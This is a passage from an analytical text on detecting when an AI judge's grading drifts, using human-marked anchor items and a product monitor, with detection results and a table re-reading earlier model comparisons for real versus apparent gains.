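The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge can set off the product alarm before enough anchor marks have accumulated. Li tested the method on answers from AI assistants and on summaries, with a change after 300 of 1,200 items. When a stricter prompt made the judge harsher, the method reached the right verdict on the assistants' answers in 91 of 120 runs with a window of 50 items, and in 110 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, it reached the right verdict in all 120 runs with the longer window.

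A subtler change needed more anchors. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash made the judge slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors and a re-marking at every fifth item, the method detected this change in all 60 runs on the assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors and a re-marking at every twentieth item, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each set.

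The product monitor tests only for falling scores, so it won't raise an alarm when progress stops. The anchor monitor is more useful for plateaus because it tests for changes in both directions, and would catch a judge whose growing strictness was hiding a gain. If both alarms go off within the window, the verdict is always that the judge changed, even if the product changed too. The human marks can also go out of date. If people's idea of a good answer has changed, the anchors still detect changes in the judge, but they measure it against the old standard.

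### The tests applied to the earlier cases

The table applies the main checks to comparisons from the preceding sections. "Room to rise" means that the newer model's scores were not close to the top of the scale.

| Comparison | Same graders? | Same tasks? | Room to rise? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE essays, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, OpenAI's test | unknown | yes | yes | undecided, with only two essays per model |
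| GRE essays, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, 200 per model | yes, blind | yes | yes | a small real gain |
| Law exams, o3 to GPT-5.5 | probably | no | little | undecided |
| Olympiad proofs, 2025 to 2026 | no | no | yes in 2025, little by 2026 | a real gain, too large for the change of graders to explain |
| Merged patches, five models | yes | yes | yes | a real gain overall, but too few models to show whether it stopped in 2025 |
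| GDPval, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | unclear | yes | little | undecided, close to the ceiling |
| Short stories, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | yes, blind | yes | yes | a large real gain |
| Zara's interviews, Zhang and Esposito | partly | no | only in a few areas | probably a real gain that a harsher reviewer hid |
| School essays, Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 as judge, Sunkavalli | no | yes, the same essays | yes | a false decline caused by the new judge |
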